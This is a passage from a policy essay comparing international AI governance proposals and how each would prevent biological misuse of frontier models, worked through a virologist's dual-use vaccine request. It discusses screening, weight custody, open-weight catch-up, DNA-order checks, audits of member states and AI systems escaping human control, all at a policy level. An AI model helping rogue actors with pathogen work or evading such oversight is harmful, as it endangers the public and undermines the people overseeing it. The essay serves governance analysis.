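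A second document, the Responsible Governance Plan, would prepare the institution itself for more dangerous models. It would specify when staff needed security clearances or stricter vetting, and when the institution should move more work to one site. Deciding this in advance is sensible, because leaders under pressure to release a model might otherwise put off expensive precautions. But neither document exists yet, and the politicians on the governing board would have to approve both.

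Hausenloy and colleagues wrote the strictest rules for staff in their plan for MAGIC, the monopoly laboratory. They were much less concerned about models below their limit on training computation, which they considered largely controllable because people supervised them. That was a reasonable description of chatbots in 2023, but it does not fit agents that work for hours with little supervision.

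Computation is also a poor measure of danger in biology. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, a relatively lightweight model trained on good genetic data can design toxins, as well as new viruses that attack bacteria. Some of these models might fall below even MAGIC's limit, which is much lower than Forethought's.

Forethought deals with misuse mainly through definitions. Its draft treaty would require the allied project's AI to be "safe", which includes being unable to help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans, such as developing new biological weapons. It would also have to be "secure", meaning that even a state could not steal it and nobody could realistically turn it into an unsafe model. These are good aims, but the treaty does not explain how the project would achieve them. The second definition also conflicts with the members' power to release a model's weights,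 since anyone who has the weights can retrain the model.

| | European CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | UN capacity network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting of people | Trust level and security clearance for sensitive work; no definition of a "qualified firm" | Background checks and monitoring of staff | No rule | No published rule |
| Task screening | Left to the future safety framework | Review of discoveries before release; no procedure for outside requests | Limits built into the model; no rule for checking users' requests | Risk assessment as part of training; no published rule for requests |
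| Custody of weights | Public, licensed or in-house, depending on the danger | One facility with no internet connection | Encrypted, with the key split among founders | No frontier model to guard |
| Logging | Possible extra monitoring of dangerous models | Monitoring of the remote "compute bank" | No rule | No published rule |
| Sanctions | Suspension or expulsion of members | Loss of chip supplies for states; prison for staff who leak secrets | Loss of AI-related trade for non-members | No published rule |
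| Checks on governments' own use | Expert advice, but no formal outside oversight of the board | Mutual checks on the training ban; no rule on use | Promises on sovereignty and persecution; no inspectors | No published rule |

The proposals cover theft in the most detail and what users may ask in the least, partly because of their purposes. Hausenloy and colleagues mainly want to prevent an AI system from escaping human control, and Forethought mainly wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence. Neither aim requires a procedure for handling alarming questions from scientists.

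Two other plans leave even more unresolved. The Frontier AI Collaborative might exclude some states, but that would not identify dangerous users in the states it admits. The Oxford blueprint for middle powers leaves the form of access undecided, so it is not yet clear who could screen users.

The UN's plans do not address misuse. This matters less for now, because its network and proposed fund would share courses, data and modest amounts of compute. However, a centre that lent out chips for work on biological data would need some of the same rules as a frontier laboratory, since a small specialised model can also be dangerous.

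### A virologist's request

Suppose a virologist wants a frontier model's help developing a vaccine against a virus that kills many of the people it infects. She works at a public university in a low-income country that belongs to the UN network but to no joint laboratory or consortium.

Much of the help a vaccine designer needs is ordinary, such as summarising published studies, planning a trial and analysing blood tests. But some of her questions are dual-use, such as how a virus might change to escape her vaccine. Someone who sees only that question cannot tell whether a vaccine designer or an attacker is asking.

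Today she would apply to the model's developer, which would decide alone or under limits set by the US government. The proposals would assign the decisions as follows.

| | Would her country qualify? | Who would choose her? | Who would check her request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI-assisted science | Only if the funders admitted foreign universities | Nobody for basic use; a panel for large projects | Unclear |
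| European CERN for AI | Not as a member | A licensed firm or a programme director | The firm or the institution, under rules nobody has written |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Probably, unless it excluded her government | Probably a local partner | Unclear |
| MAGIC | Only if it joined the ban | Nobody, because outsiders could not query the model | No procedure |
| Intelsat for AGI | Yes, while in good standing | Nobody; she could buy queries | The model's built-in limits; no appeal |
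| Oxford partnership | No right of access | Perhaps a licensed firm | Undecided |
| UN capacity network | Yes | Her national centre | No published rule |

The European laboratory's programmes can accept universities from outside countries, so a programme director might invite her. But the sensitive parts of her work would probably put the programme in the upper security tier, which is largely closed to outsiders. She could more easily join a programme on crop disease. If the laboratory had licensed its model instead, she would depend on a company deciding that a small foreign customer was worth the legal risk.

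Under Forethought's treaty, her country would have to show that it had not trained a model above the limit without permission. That should be easy for a country with hardly any AI chips, although the treaty does not specify who would verify the claim. She could then buy access to whichever models the project had opened to outsiders. If the model refused to answer her question about future variants, nobody would be required to reconsider the refusal.

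The researcher's membership of the UN network would help most with her ordinary work. The national centre might train her students and find an open model for analysing her samples. It could write to a developer on her behalf, but it has no agreement obliging the developer to listen. The proposed Global Fund would not help with this problem either.

Screening would also turn away many honest people, even if it were fairly accurate. Suppose 10,000 biologists apply and one of them wants to cause an epidemic. If the check stops 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones, it will probably stop the attacker, but it will also reject about 500 legitimate researchers. Preventing an epidemic might justify those rejections. But they would probably fall most heavily on researchers from universities unfamiliar to the reviewers, and some of those researchers study diseases that nobody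 else is studying.

A better procedure would review the project once instead of judging each question without context. Her national biosafety authority could confirm that her laboratory exists and is fit to handle the virus. A small panel that included virologists could then approve the planned work within a few weeks. After that, the service would log her questions and raise an alarm if they departed from the plan. For the most sensitive questions, the panel's own scientists could use the model and send her only the results she needed for the vaccine. A different panel should hear appeals.

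The UN network could not expect all its centres to hire people to prevent misuse. One or two regional centres could do it for the rest, perhaps following Britain's example. The British government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind also plans to provide trusted access to its Gemini models, according to Hindustan Times. The lab will use AI to look for medicines and vaccines and will also work to prevent its use for weapons, so experts on the benefits and experts on the dangers should be able to talk to each other. A regional centre would still have to persuade the companies to take part, and it would have much less money to offer.

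### Does central hosting solve the problem?

Supporters of a shared project can argue that it should offer only structured access to a frontier model, without ever distributing the weights. The project could then screen its users and improve its safeguards after each failure, which is impossible once thousands of people have their own copies.

The argument is sound for the model in question, but attackers can use other models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier by only months. If the gap were six months and a shared service began screening access to a new ability in January, anyone could download a model with that ability in July. Honest users of the service would still face forms, delays and refusals, which attackers could avoid by running the downloaded model on a few rented machines.

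If governments needed two years to set up a joint project, as they did with Intelsat, open-weight developers would probably have matched the models that first alarmed governments well before the project opened. Its screening would then be useful only for whatever new abilities its own models had.

The objection has limits, though. Open models that are generally a few months behind may take longer to catch up in some areas. Their developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and a weaker model may make the same mistakes that caused beginners to fail in Hong and colleagues' trial. Running a very large model also takes expensive machines. These obstacles would stop a lone attacker more often than a government or a wealthy group, but Anthropic's clearest warning concerned well-resourced actors.

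A delay can also be valuable in itself. Anthropic's Project Glasswing used a delay to repair software flaws. Biological threats take longer to address because a new vaccine needs trials and factories, but a few months could still be enough to improve disease monitoring or tell suppliers which orders to watch for.

A joint project could try to close the gap by law. MAGIC's members would ban other advanced models, open or not. An effective ban would stop new ones from appearing but could not recall those that people had already downloaded. Forethought's treaty would require permission only for the largest training runs, so members could keep publishing smaller models, and better algorithms would make such models more capable every year. The project could lower its limit but would then have to license and inspect many more developers.

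Checks outside AI are less vulnerable to this problem. RAND, as quoted by Hindustan Times, recommends combining access restrictions with screening of the materials needed for a weapon, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Someone who has designed a virus on a computer still needs the physical DNA, and a supplier can check the order whichever model the customer used. In an open letter in June, scientists and AI company staff called for tighter control of synthetic DNA, according to enikos.gr, and the United States has since introduced new rules on ordering it.

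Neither MAGIC nor Forethought's treaty requires members to license DNA suppliers and make them check who their customers are. Adding this requirement would be fairly simple, because both proposals already set out what members must do in exchange for benefits. Suppliers in countries outside the agreement would remain a weakness, so the rule would be more effective in a broad agreement than in a small alliance.

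### Misuse by a member state

Good security should make it hard for criminals or foreign spies to steal a shared model, but it does little to prevent misuse by a member government with authorized access.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. Some recent requests about pathogens appeared to come from state laboratories abroad, according to enikos.gr. These requests could have had a legitimate purpose, because state laboratories also develop vaccines, and a government might ask about a weapon in order to defend against it. A company may therefore already have to judge a foreign government's purposes from a few questions.

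A treaty promise may not be enough to prevent misuse. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built up a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention has never had inspectors. A joint AI project that relied on its member governments' promises could have the same weakness.

Each detailed proposal leaves room for this kind of misuse. Under MAGIC, member states might eventually deploy general-purpose systems that the consortium considered safe. The isolated building would no longer protect those systems, and the proposal has no rule on what an army or a police force could do with them. Members would check one another's compliance with the training ban, not how they used the deployed systems.

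Forethought's treaty includes a commitment to non-members in good standing that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty or to persecute people at home. The project should also prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. However, enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, so the United States would have enough votes to block any penalty against itself.

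The treaty's test for outside countries also has a gap. A country would lose its good standing by training a forbidden model or attacking a member. A government that secretly used the project's models to help develop a biological weapon might have done neither, at least until it used the weapon. A better test would also consider the purpose of a country's work and require the country to allow investigations.

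In the European blueprint, no outside body would formally oversee the board of government representatives. The Centre for Future Generations relies instead on openness, through whistleblower protection, public safety assessments and disclosure of what models can do, including during training. These measures would make it harder to hide a project from staff and the public. They would be weakest in the upper security tier, where the institution would have good reasons for secrecy and governments would be most tempted to misuse the models.

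The blueprint also suggests research on tamper-resistant hardware that could help verify how people use AI chips. If the hardware worked, members might be able to confirm, without reading another government's files, that its machines were running only approved models. The hardware would not show whether an approved model was answering questions about a vaccine or a weapon.

The most direct remedy is to keep the records out of reach of the government that makes the requests. Auditors from several member countries could keep the logs, examine a sample, and suspend a ministry's account just as they could a private user's. For the most dangerous subjects, a project could adapt Forethought's idea of splitting the key to the weights, so that a government's request would go ahead only if reviewers from two other members agreed.

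Governments would dislike foreign audits of their AI use. A defence ministry studying a possible attack would not want the auditors to learn which weaknesses it has found, and the logs would be valuable to spies. Members might accept audits of medicine and civilian research but insist on an exemption for national security. That would exclude the work that most needs checking, so it would be safer to deny the military any access to the most capable biological functions than to let it use them unobserved.

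### A separate oversight body

The projects' own managers are badly placed to fill these gaps because they want their models to succeed, and the governments they would have to investigate pay their salaries. An outside body could test the models, inspect the logs and hear complaints, whether a project belonged to nine allies or to the whole world.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body discussed an international AI agency in its 2024 report but did not recommend creating one. It thought governments might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5 is some evidence that the risks have become more serious since then. A Finnish–Norwegian "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" raised the subject again in September 2026, as did a letter from scientists in October.

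The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and inspects their facilities to check that they do not divert material to weapons. It is a useful precedent for combining access with inspection. The virologist's government could accept visits to its laboratories in return for the right to apply for a restricted model, with applications judged by a published standard and open to appeal. Poor countries would then have a reason to welcome inspectors, who might otherwise look like agents of rich countries.

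Inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and check the result against a country's records. AI inspectors could count chips, but a dangerous answer is text that someone can memorise. They would need logs from the computers that ran the model, and biologists and security experts to interpret them. A country with its own copy of the weights could run the model somewhere else and show inspectors harmless records. An oversight body would therefore be much more effective if projects answered queries centrally instead of handing out weights.

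An inspection body would also need a legal right to enter, because if it relied on invitations, it could lose access, as Britain's AI Security Institute did. The treaty or contract creating a shared project should give inspectors access from the start, and the project should have to stop releasing new models if a member shut them out.

The body would need some independence from the states it inspected. For example, it could receive funding for several years at a time and choose its technical staff by open competition, while an assembly of governments set the rules. The staff should be able to suspend a user immediately if they found an urgent danger. Governments other than the accused state could vote on longer penalties. The staff who decide whether to reject the virologist should not also hear her appeal.

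Critics can fairly object that another office would cause more delay and give more people access to dangerous information. Both problems would be smaller if the office checked a sample of requests instead of every one, and if only a few specialists saw the most sensitive records. Political objections would be harder to overcome. The Trump administration has opposed global governance of AI, and even Miotti now rejects a global regulator.

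A body could start with less power. Developers and a few governments could ask it to review the tests behind system cards and hear appeals from researchers rejected by trusted-user programmes. Neither job requires a worldwide treaty. Outside reviewers could examine the evidence that MCNAIR could see only in summary, and a rejected virologist would get a second opinion from someone with no product to sell. Companies might welcome this, since an independent panel's approval would give them some protection against accusations that they had helped a terrorist or wrongly denied a scientist access.

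Such a panel could not stop a powerful government determined to misuse AI. The nuclear agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto any action there. An AI agency that also relied on the Council for enforcement would have real authority over the virologist's country but very little over the two countries best able to build dangerous models.
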